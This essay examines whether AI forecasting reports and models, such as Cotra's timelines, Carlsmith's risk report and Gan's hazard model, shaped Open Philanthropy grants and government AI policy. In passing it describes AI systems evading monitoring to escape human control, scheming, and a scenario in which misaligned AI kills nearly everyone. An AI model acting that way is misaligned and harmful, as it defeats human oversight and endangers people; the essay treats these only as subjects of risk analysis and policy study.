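A written argument can show that postponing a training run delays dangerous AI without showing by how much. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

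The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The result depends on the assumption that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and use what they find in the postponed run, so most of the time isn't lost. The figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't apply to a six-week halt to all research.

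Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Waiting slows research directly, because staff have to work with an older model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), and Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

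| Waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

In the simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 120 days, because the wait applies repeatedly while AI is speeding up its own development. A reader without a model might guess 60. The simulated delay is still far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that this is because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

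Lifland's longer delays depend on the generous assumption that, from January 2027, the rule covers every small improvement to a model. If companies had to wait only after major releases, the rule would cause less delay. The two sets of estimates also only weakly confirm each other, since both come from the same model, which did not predict the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November. The ranking seems more reliable than the number of days, because a repeated wait that slows research should matter more than a single late training run that doesn't slow it.

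When Amodei called six weeks very substantial, he was comparing it with the gaps between leading American AI companies, which he wrote are rarely more than a few months. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead, so the delay could weaken Anthropic's competitive position even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. He also said the delay's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the internal numbers that someone could steal to copy it. The simulation doesn't estimate how much either improved, so anyone judging the delay on those grounds needs an account of what Anthropic did with the six weeks.

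### What a year of safety research might buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turned the AI Futures Project's proposals into an economic model. In it, a company divides its growing computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The danger in any month is:

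Hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger. *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>.

Gan compares full-speed development with a policy he calls learn-then-replay. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can do this with an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until the 30th month. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

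The prose proposal could argue that more safety research reduces risk. Gan's model estimates by how much, but its inputs come from the same proposal. The AI Futures Project had written that a full-speed takeoff might carry a 75 percent risk and that a limit on risk might lower this to 40 percent. It gave both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan treated the safer case as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research must be to produce that reduction. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 1.39, and 40 percent to 0.51. After allowing for the small danger during the pause, Gan found that each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

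Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan says that his numbers show what the group's judgements imply and are not estimates. The 8 percent allows for safety research that is 31 percent less productive than the fitted rate, but it still depends on that rate.

Another important assumption is that lessons from today's models will still apply to stronger ones. In a simpler policy, the company pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety. This lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent if all the knowledge carries over, but only to about 31 percent if half is lost by the end of the period. Growth in computing power also matters. Without it, the late company would still need half its computing power for development and would have less left for safety.

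Gan's more useful result is the condition under which a company can cap the monthly danger without delaying any advance in AI by more than a year. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety knowledge, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, and the company has 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits. Even a regulator who doesn't believe the 8 percent can learn from this to measure the productivity of safety research.

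In the model, a foreign rival is only the reason for the deadline. When Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, added a rival that races from six months behind, two of the rules raised global risk instead of lowering it. These were a monthly risk limit and a rule that companies use older models for research. Both still lowered the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe, but they slow the leader late in the period, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up. The AI Futures Project had wanted a late slowdown because time is most valuable then. Its argument may be right for one country, but the model with a rival shows that whether a late slowdown raises or lowers risk, and by how much, can depend on who else is racing.

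### One chain or many perspectives

Gan's 8 percent comes from one chain of calculations, so an error in the estimated productivity of safety research directly changes the result. Karnofsky called this sequence thinking in a 2014 GiveWell post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker works out a recommendation from each of several perspectives, then weighs the recommendations against each other.

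Sequence and cluster thinkers differ mainly in how they treat an uncertain argument for an enormous benefit. Suppose a speculative model implies that the training programme would return 300 units per dollar instead of 3. A sequence thinker who uses that figure will fund the programme even if the chance of late arrival is only 5 percent, because the expected return is 15. A cluster thinker counts the model as one reason in favour and limits its influence, so raising the estimate to 30,000 wouldn't help the programme. If similar programmes have usually disappointed and experienced teachers doubt the plan, a cluster thinker can still choose the quick grants.

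Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions because a long chain of reasoning often contains a badly wrong number or omits something important. An extreme result is a sign that this may have happened. He also thought that successful forecasters tend to combine many perspectives rather than rely on one big theory. He still valued sequence thinking for discussion and for discovering new ideas, because it makes assumptions explicit.

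Limiting each perspective's influence can hide the difference when one option really is hundreds of times better than another. Early work on AI safety could lose out this way, because familiar perspectives favour problems with a record of successful projects. Karnofsky's method also gives no formula for the limits or weights, so a funder could adjust them until the preferred option won. An outsider would find this harder to detect than a changed parameter in a program.

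Counting how many methods agree can mislead when they share evidence. Most of the methods that Lifland and colleagues compared in November 2026 pointed to 2027, but several relied on information from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different source.

The two kinds of thinking don't match the two kinds of document exactly. Carlsmith wrote his 2021 report in prose, but he multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which is sequence thinking. His later report on scheming balances several considerations and is closer to cluster thinking.

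### How precise a number needs to be

A funder who combines perspectives by judgement may wonder whether to state the result as 35 percent or as "unlikely". Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether such precision helps on geopolitical questions in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded 888,328 tournament forecasts to broader categories, like those people express in words, and rescored them. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and this wasn't only because of very high or low probabilities or questions about the near future.

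The loss matters most near a threshold. On the scale that American intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" covers probabilities from 20 to 45 percent. If the chance of late arrival in the funding example is 25 percent, the training programme returns 0.75, which is less than the quick grants return. If the chance is 40 percent, the programme returns 1.2, which is more. A foundation told only that late arrival is "unlikely" therefore can't choose between them. Words would have been enough for the range from 65 to 85 percent, because the programme returns more than the grants throughout it.

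Friedman and colleagues could score participants' forecasts because events settled the questions within the few years of the tournament. Participants could also learn from their mistakes. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 or learn from its errors, so the study doesn't show that the difference between 5 and 6 percent is meaningful in such a forecast. The study also tested how finely to state a probability, not whether people decide better after reading an argument or using a model. To test that, researchers would have to give some readers a case as an argument and others the same case as a model, then compare their decisions.

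Models can produce precise answers even when their inputs are guesses. In Gan's study of international agreements, a pause between two rival countries can last until month 18.9, when deterring a secret breakout becomes too expensive. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they can't sustain a pause at all. The decimal is useful to researchers checking the calculation, but a diplomat would do better to find out what monitoring costs.

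## Did funders act on the reports or the models?

Open Philanthropy's use of argument reports and quantitative models is better documented than any other funder's. It commissioned both, but commissioning, believing or citing them would not mean it acted on them unless they also changed its grants.

An older case shows what evidence of that would look like. In 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented their report to two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who soon introduced a bill to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* quotes Nunn, who later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. Nunn was one of the decision-makers,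 and he named the document, its effect and the timing. But Carter recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their staff had already been working on a similar plan, so they might have introduced much the same bill without him.

For Cotra's model and Carlsmith's report, there is plenty of public evidence about what people at the foundation believed, but very little of Nunn's kind.

### A priority older than the documents

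Neither document existed in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that he needed a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years to rank AI risk as highly as he did. Open Philanthropy had already begun making grants. By the end of 2019, it had made 20 of the 37 grants it lists as at least partly motivated by AI governance, including one to OpenAI in 2017. Cotra did not release her draft until September 2020.

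Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that biological anchors was the biggest input to his thinking about timelines that didn't rest on trusting other people. This is good evidence that he took the model seriously, but it concerns his timelines rather than his grants. In 2016, before the model existed, he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more and tied that number to the priority of the cause. He gave the same number in November 2021, in a passage he quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*.

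The model could still have mattered to Karnofsky's decision, even though its result was consistent with his existing view. If Cotra had found a 1 percent chance by 2036 instead of 15, he might have moved money to other causes. A foundation can reasonably pay for a check it expects to pass. But Karnofsky doesn't seem to have said in advance what result would have changed the budget, so it is hard to tell whether the model was a real test or a better justification for a decision he had already made.

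### How the foundation explained its grants

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* appeared within a few months of Cotra's draft but did not use her forecast dates. It cites her once, in a footnote, for the wording of a definition. The foundation expected advanced AI "in the coming decades" but gave no probability for any year and no estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

Its main difficulty was working out whether a policy would help at all. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. The foundation calls this sign uncertainty and illustrates it with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

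First grant: 0.4 × 100 = 40 units

Second grant: 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units

The possible harm doubles the cost of a unit of benefit from $25,000 to $50,000, which may rule out the grant. This calculation doesn't include a date, so an earlier forecast wouldn't settle whether regulation helps. In 2020 the foundation was still paying for research on such questions. It said it had no concrete list of goals to pursue because its expectations were changing too much.

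The foundation therefore favoured grants that looked useful under many assumptions, such as scholarships, research on how AI might develop, and advice for governments. It also said its yearly spending in the area depended heavily on staff time and on which opportunities staff came across. Both can easily affect spending more than a changed forecast does. These explanations cover only governance, though. In technical research on AI alignment, the foundation was less often unsure whether a grant would do good or harm.

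Staff beliefs also did not always decide which grants were made. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, recalled that Open Philanthropy used to refer grants to Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, and that Good Ventures almost never refused. Outsiders could then assume that most staff considered a rejected project less cost-effective than the ones they recommended. The commenter added that the relationship has since changed substantially and some trust has broken down, so it is now riskier to infer what staff believe from which projects get funded.

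### Yudkowsky's accusation

In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had held bad views about timelines and risk, that these views had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median timeline of about 30 years and Carlsmith's risk estimate of 5 percent.

His most direct evidence was an in-person conversation in which, as he recalled it, Open Philanthropy staff told him that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of the foundation's view. He said they also told him that MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly that view and should address it if it wanted money.

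He asked for evidence against his account. It had to show that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, someone who expected AI in less than 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10 percent, had been able to direct substantial funding on that basis, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count dissenting blog posts by staff or a public concession that AI had a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who, while others shout for everyone to get into the lifeboats, announces a 10 percent chance that the ship will sink as early as next week.

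Yudkowsky's conversation is first-hand evidence, but he gave no names or date, and it concerned his own institute's prospects. Reputation seems to have affected those prospects too. One commenter recalled a write-up in which the foundation said it had considered granting MIRI anything from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest amount because of the signal a larger one would send. The same commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. If the commenter recalled the write-up correctly, the size of that grant depended partly on how it would look, which neither Cotra's nor Carlsmith's number could have settled.

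### What people around the foundation believed

Several replies included forecasts made before ChatGPT's release. The table combines these with Cotra's and Carlsmith's figures and a small survey of AI risk researchers. The figures don't all describe the same event, so only large differences between them are informative.

| Who | When | Timeline | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people at a Future of Humanity Institute exercise | 2017 | Medians from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle | – |
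| Cotra | 2020 | Median of about 2050 | – |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | 65% by 2070 | 5%, raised in 2022 to more than 10% |
| Four Open Philanthropy staff in the survey | 2021 | – | 6%, 35%, 50% and 50% |
| Karnofsky | November 2021 | 50% by 2060 | – |
| Karnofsky | August 2022 | – | Little sympathy for confidence below 10% or above 90% |

Toby Ord, the philosopher who ran the 2017 exercise, posted its dates on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. The dates count against Yudkowsky's claim that "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists based there, shared the long timelines. They are weak evidence of what the people who controlled the money believed, because the Future of Humanity Institute received grants from Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people in the foundation's orbit generally had shorter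 AI timelines than those in Cotra's report, and that some close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years.

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky, a co-founder and leader of the foundation, said publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the risk of AI takeover was under 10 percent. This is the best answer to the second half of Yudkowsky's challenge. Yudkowsky didn't find it helpful and suspected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and often criticises the foundation, thought Karnofsky had meant something catastrophic, and Karnofsky confirmed it. But Karnofsky's statement was a single sentence, far less than a campaign, and the foundation's best-known publication on the subject was still the one with the 5 percent estimate.

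One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with the foundation. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was worth getting into without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this is accurate, it supports the claim by the foundation's defenders that influential people did consider early dates. It also supports the part of Yudkowsky's complaint that outsiders mostly saw the later ones.

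Davidson's takeoff study implied earlier dates than Cotra's and first appeared about two months after ChatGPT, which raised a similar question about whether the foundation had waited until short timelines were respectable. An engineer who had worked on the simulation replied that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and an almost final report well before ChatGPT came out. The foundation was evidently willing to fund an analysis that pointed to earlier dates, but this doesn't show whether its grantmakers used it.

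### Did the beliefs control the grants?

A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, partly agreed with Yudkowsky's description. The researcher thought a 30-year median and a 10 percent chance of ruin were about right as a single summary of Open Philanthropy's views around 2020, although it left out a lot of detail. But the researcher didn't think these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to act on shorter timelines and higher risks, where their work can do more.

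A funder can have good reason to concentrate on early AI arrival while believing it is unlikely. Suppose a funder sees a 15 percent chance that AI arrives early. A dollar spent preparing for early arrival produces 10 units of value if AI does arrive early, because hardly anyone else is preparing for it, and nothing otherwise. A dollar spent preparing for late arrival produces 1 unit if AI arrives late, and nothing otherwise. The expected values are 1.5 and 0.85 units, so this funder should concentrate on early arrival. Someone who looked only at the grants might wrongly guess that the funder's median forecast was for early arrival.

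Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought this was roughly what had happened. He believed most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years and risk above 10 percent. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 post as evidence on timelines and acknowledged that he had offered no comparable evidence on risk. He thought the foundation's AI safety work would have looked very different if it had done whatever was best assuming late arrival and low risk. He had considered Carlsmith's low estimate silly at the time, and he believed most people working on the foundation's AI risk grants had higher estimates.

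Karnofsky, who oversaw that work from 2016 to 2022, objected to judging decisions by forecasts at all. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, and who puts much less work into a full probability distribution over its future price. He had thought a 10 to 50 percent chance of AI by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He had also spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years.

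By the time of the exchange, he put the chance of AI by about 2031 above 50 percent. He allowed that his old timelines might count as bad, but he didn't think better ones would have led to better grants. Many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted the foundation to spend more aggressively on alignment research and work less on policy, and some had treated the amount of money spent as a goal in itself. He thought following their advice would have been worse in many cases, even if AI turned out to be a year away.

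I find this mostly persuasive as a defence of the grants, with the obvious reservation that Karnofsky was judging his own record.

If the same grants made sense with a 10 percent chance of AI by 2036 and with a 50 percent chance, then the 15 percent estimate from Cotra's model can't have had much to do with choosing them. This argument defends the foundation against Yudkowsky's charge that the numbers controlled its money, but it also weakens the case that the model was useful to grantmakers.

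Yudkowsky replied that grants made "just in case" tend to buy papers that do more harm than good. He said that funders select researchers who suit them and that researchers know what their funder wants to hear, but he had no estimate of how much each contributed. The former grantee remembered the foundation trying to prevent the second problem. A staff member had refused to tell the grantee what they believed about AI, so that grantees wouldn't adapt their work to it, which the grantee found frustrating. But refusing to answer in a meeting can't achieve much when the foundation's staff have published long reports containing their estimates.

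Nobody in the exchange named a grant that would have been larger, smaller or absent without Cotra's model or Carlsmith's report. The grants alone can't show whether either document influenced funders. One commenter asked why the foundation had given money to OpenAI in 2017 and noted that long timelines, short timelines or something unrelated to timelines could each explain it. Better evidence would be a grantmaker's ranking of the same applicants before and after reading one of the documents, or an internal memo that cited a forecast as the reason for a decision.

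The participants also argued almost entirely about two headline numbers. Neither side asked whether Carlsmith's account of how AI could go wrong had led anyone to fund different research, although that is how an argument report is most likely to change a grant.

### Prizes for changing the foundation's mind

The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest was a more direct attempt to let outside arguments influence Open Philanthropy. Entrants wrote about either how likely it is that someone will develop AGI by 2043 or, if someone develops it by 2070, how likely it is that losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of the foundation's staff judged the essays by how much they informed the panel's own thinking.

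Six essays shared the $225,000. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish won one of the two first prizes. They argued that people who expect either great wealth or extinction within 30 years have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should be high if investors foresee transformative AI, but rates were not high. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly exceed what its developers can control.

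David Wheaton argued that the behaviour Carlsmith calls scheming is less than 1 percent likely by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff based starting estimates of the risk on comparable past events. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe. Alex Bates combined the two formats by replacing the single probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises with distributions. He found that the risk was well below the average in most simulated worlds.

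Every winner gave a reason to expect AI later or to worry about it less. Yudkowsky said this was predictable, because an institution that wants to look open-minded rewards critics who tell it to go further in the direction it already favours. Another commenter replied that one could tell an equally plausible story in which the foundation rewards views more extreme than its own to look moderate. The commenter also doubted that one contest was much evidence, and had the impression that the foundation wasn't excited about the entries.

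How strongly the result suggests that the judges favoured one direction depends on what people submitted. If the judges were indifferent to direction and half of the strong entries argued for lower risk or later dates, the chance that all six winners would do so was 1.6 percent. If 80 percent of the strong entries did, the chance was 26 percent. Judges could also favour such essays for an innocent reason, since people who work on AI risk have usually heard the arguments for worrying and learn more from a good argument against it. The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays, and the prizes don't show that anyone changed a grant.

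Yudkowsky also criticised the forecasters the foundation paid, who he suspected could sense which kind of disagreement it wanted. The commenter replied that forecasters trying to please the foundation would have predicted much higher spending on training runs. Cotra's model projected a billion-dollar run in 2025, but in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. The commenter thought the simpler explanation was that almost everyone had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters more than most. Yudkowsky partly accepted this and said he should think somewhat worse of the average superforecaster's judgement about AI.

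The contest had begun at another funder, the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier led Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, ran the fund. In September 2022 it published its own probabilities and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them substantially. It gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Because the fund published its numbers first, outsiders could have checked whether an argument changed its beliefs, and then whether its grants changed too. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the fund had awarded the prizes.

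## Did governments use either format?

The best evidence that a document influenced a government would be a statement from the people who wrote a rule that the document was one of their reasons, as Senator Nunn said of the 1991 task force's report. An official citation is weaker evidence, because officials also cite work to support decisions they have already made. Readership is weaker still. Timing alone is not evidence, because researchers have published so much about AI since 2023 that any new rule was bound to follow some report or forecast.

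### The vice president and *AI 2027*

JD Vance, the US vice president, is the most prominent official known to have read one of these documents. In May 2025 the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Less than a week later, Vance told Douthat in another interview that he had read *AI 2027*.

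Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that this could leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

Readers of *AI 2027* disagreed about this. One critic thought that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, rather than see it as a way of losing to China, it had failed completely. Another reader found that uncharitable. This reader argued that American policymakers had spent more than a decade treating every new technology as a contest with China, so getting a vice president even to consider a pause because AI might escape human control was an immensely good result for one piece of writing.

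The second reader gives Vance a little too much credit, since Douthat brought up the pause. But the critic blames the scenario for a view Vance already held. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

The scenario also supports both readings, since one reader may conclude that racing is fatal and another that China is dangerously close. China steals the leading American company's best model, and a Chinese company is only months behind when researchers find signs that the newest American AI is misaligned. A committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other they slow down and people stay in control.

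The story, rather than the models behind it, seems to have reached Vance. His answer didn't depend on a date, a doubling time or a probability. His question about China was unaffected when the forecasters later moved their medians by years and a critic attacked the structure of their timeline model. The newspaper's headline for the Kokotajlo interview, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", included the year but not the rest of the probability distribution. The models may have helped indirectly by making the story credible enough to interest a newspaper columnist, but nobody has shown that they did.

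Kokotajlo recommends a use of the story that doesn't depend on its dates being right. In a podcast for Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, he argued that anyone with a plan for AI should subject it to "scenario scrutiny" by working out what would happen if they carried it out. He thinks many plans fail this test. Vance did something similar when he asked what China would do after an American pause, though Kokotajlo might have preferred him to ask the same question about continuing the race.

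There is no sign that the *AI 2027* scenario changed a policy. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, does not cite the scenario.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also paid for a long prose report, the International AI Safety Report. Leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government commissioned the second edition, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had full control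 over the content.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Their chapter on loss of control covers much of the same material as Carlsmith's 2021 report. They write that AI systems could permanently escape human control only if three conditions held. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as evading monitoring and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy the systems somewhere that gave them the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to make payments.

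Unlike Carlsmith's six premises, this list separates the propensity to undermine control from the other conditions. But Bengio and colleagues attach no probabilities to the conditions or to the outcome. They conclude only that the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain and that it could be extremely severe. A finance ministry could not use the chapter to compare the risk numerically with that of a pandemic, and a reader who disagreed with the chapter could not recalculate the risk using different estimates.

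They handle expert disagreement by describing each side and citing some of its literature. They cite six works for the view that human extinction is plausible, including one in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues from four premises that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. Dung's work is a short argument report, so the format reached an official document, though not through Carlsmith's version. They cite four works for the view that such outcomes are implausible, but two of these are studies of the sceptics' arguments rather than cases made by sceptics. Officials can learn from this that experts disagree, but they would have to read the sources to find out which condition the two sides disagree about most.

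Bengio and colleagues use numbers more freely when discussing the speed of AI progress. They report a pilot study by METR that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that estimates rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They don't specify whose estimates rose, but it must have been the superforecasters', since the specialists' median was already 20 percent. When discussing the possibility that AI research will speed itself up, they cite a 2025 essay that Davidson co-wrote, which grew out of his takeoff work.

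Davidson was also one of the writers, as were Rose Hadshar, who had compared Cotra's inputs with forecasters' answers, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The informal reviewers included Garfinkel, Lifland and Hobbhahn. People who had built or criticised the earlier reports and models therefore helped write or review an official document. This shows that governments valued their expertise, but not that their estimates persuaded anyone.

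Numbers from different sources don't always fit together in such a synthesis. In their summary of likely progress, Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030. A page later, they calculate that it will grow about 3,000-fold if the recent trend of fivefold growth a year continues. The first figure matches three years of fivefold growth and the second matches five. Bengio and colleagues may have assumed different starting dates or limits, but they don't explain the gap. In Davidson's simulation, every later calculation uses the same growth rate, so a reader would at least know which rate produced the result.

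The report also goes out of date quickly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the first edition needed two updates before the year ended because AI was improving too fast for an annual report to keep up.

### From a report to a rule

Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Kanishka Narayan of the United Kingdom called it an essential tool for policymakers, and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India said it helps shape national strategies. Neither named a policy his government had adopted or changed because of it. Forewords are evidence of political support, and governments have reason to praise a report they sponsor.

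The link between a prose report and a law is clearer in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on AI safety and asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its first listed author, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the International AI Safety Report. In September 2025, Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In the law's findings, the legislature credited the expert group with recommending "sound principles" for AI policy.

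This comes close to Nunn's kind of evidence, because the legislators named the group whose advice they had taken. It also has the same weakness, since California might have passed something similar without the experts. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, had also written the vetoed bill, and he introduced the new one before the experts finished. Their report isn't much like Carlsmith's either. It draws lessons from the history of industries such as tobacco and energy, and it estimates neither the probability of catastrophe nor the date of human-level AI.

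### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments have commissioned scenarios too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios for AI in 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
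| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can browse the web and correct its own errors | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that would take a person a month, with only high-level direction | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

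The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and doesn't rank them. This makes them easy for governments with different views to accept, but their accuracy is hard to score. The first scenario already looks too pessimistic about what AI can do, because by late 2026 the leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But no one had assigned that scenario a probability, so it can't be counted as a wrong forecast.

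The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, carried out a similar exercise. It developed five scenarios in 2023 and published them in 2025. The scenarios started from uncertainties such as what the best models will be able to do, who will own them, how safe they will be and how people will use them. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* was meant to help policymakers develop policies that would work in very different futures. It left out government interventions so that officials could add their own and see how each one fared.

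*AI 2027*, by contrast, follows a single detailed path. Readers can see how one decision leads to the next but have little idea what would happen if the early events went differently. GO-Science covers more futures in less detail, and the official has to supply the decisions. Its design seems better for testing a particular policy, which might work in one future and fail in another. *AI 2027* is better at showing how rivals could react to each other, which is what Vance was worried about.

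GO-Science replaced its scenarios in June 2026 because capabilities, investment, adoption and geopolitics had changed so much. The five new scenarios, set out in full in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, are based on six critical uncertainties and are called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The last is a sign that British officials now treat a fast takeoff, which Davidson had to define for his readers in 2023, as a standard possibility to plan for. The term is much older than Davidson's simulation, so its use isn't evidence that they got the idea from him.

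GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* says the earlier scenarios had been "used widely across government" and were in regular demand. No one can make as strong a claim about the use of Cotra's model or Carlsmith's report. But GO-Science wrote the scenarios itself and doesn't identify a decision they changed. It also states that the new scenarios are not government policy.

### FLOP thresholds in law

Legislation did use the units of Cotra's and Davidson's models. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.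 Companies training a model above that threshold had to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

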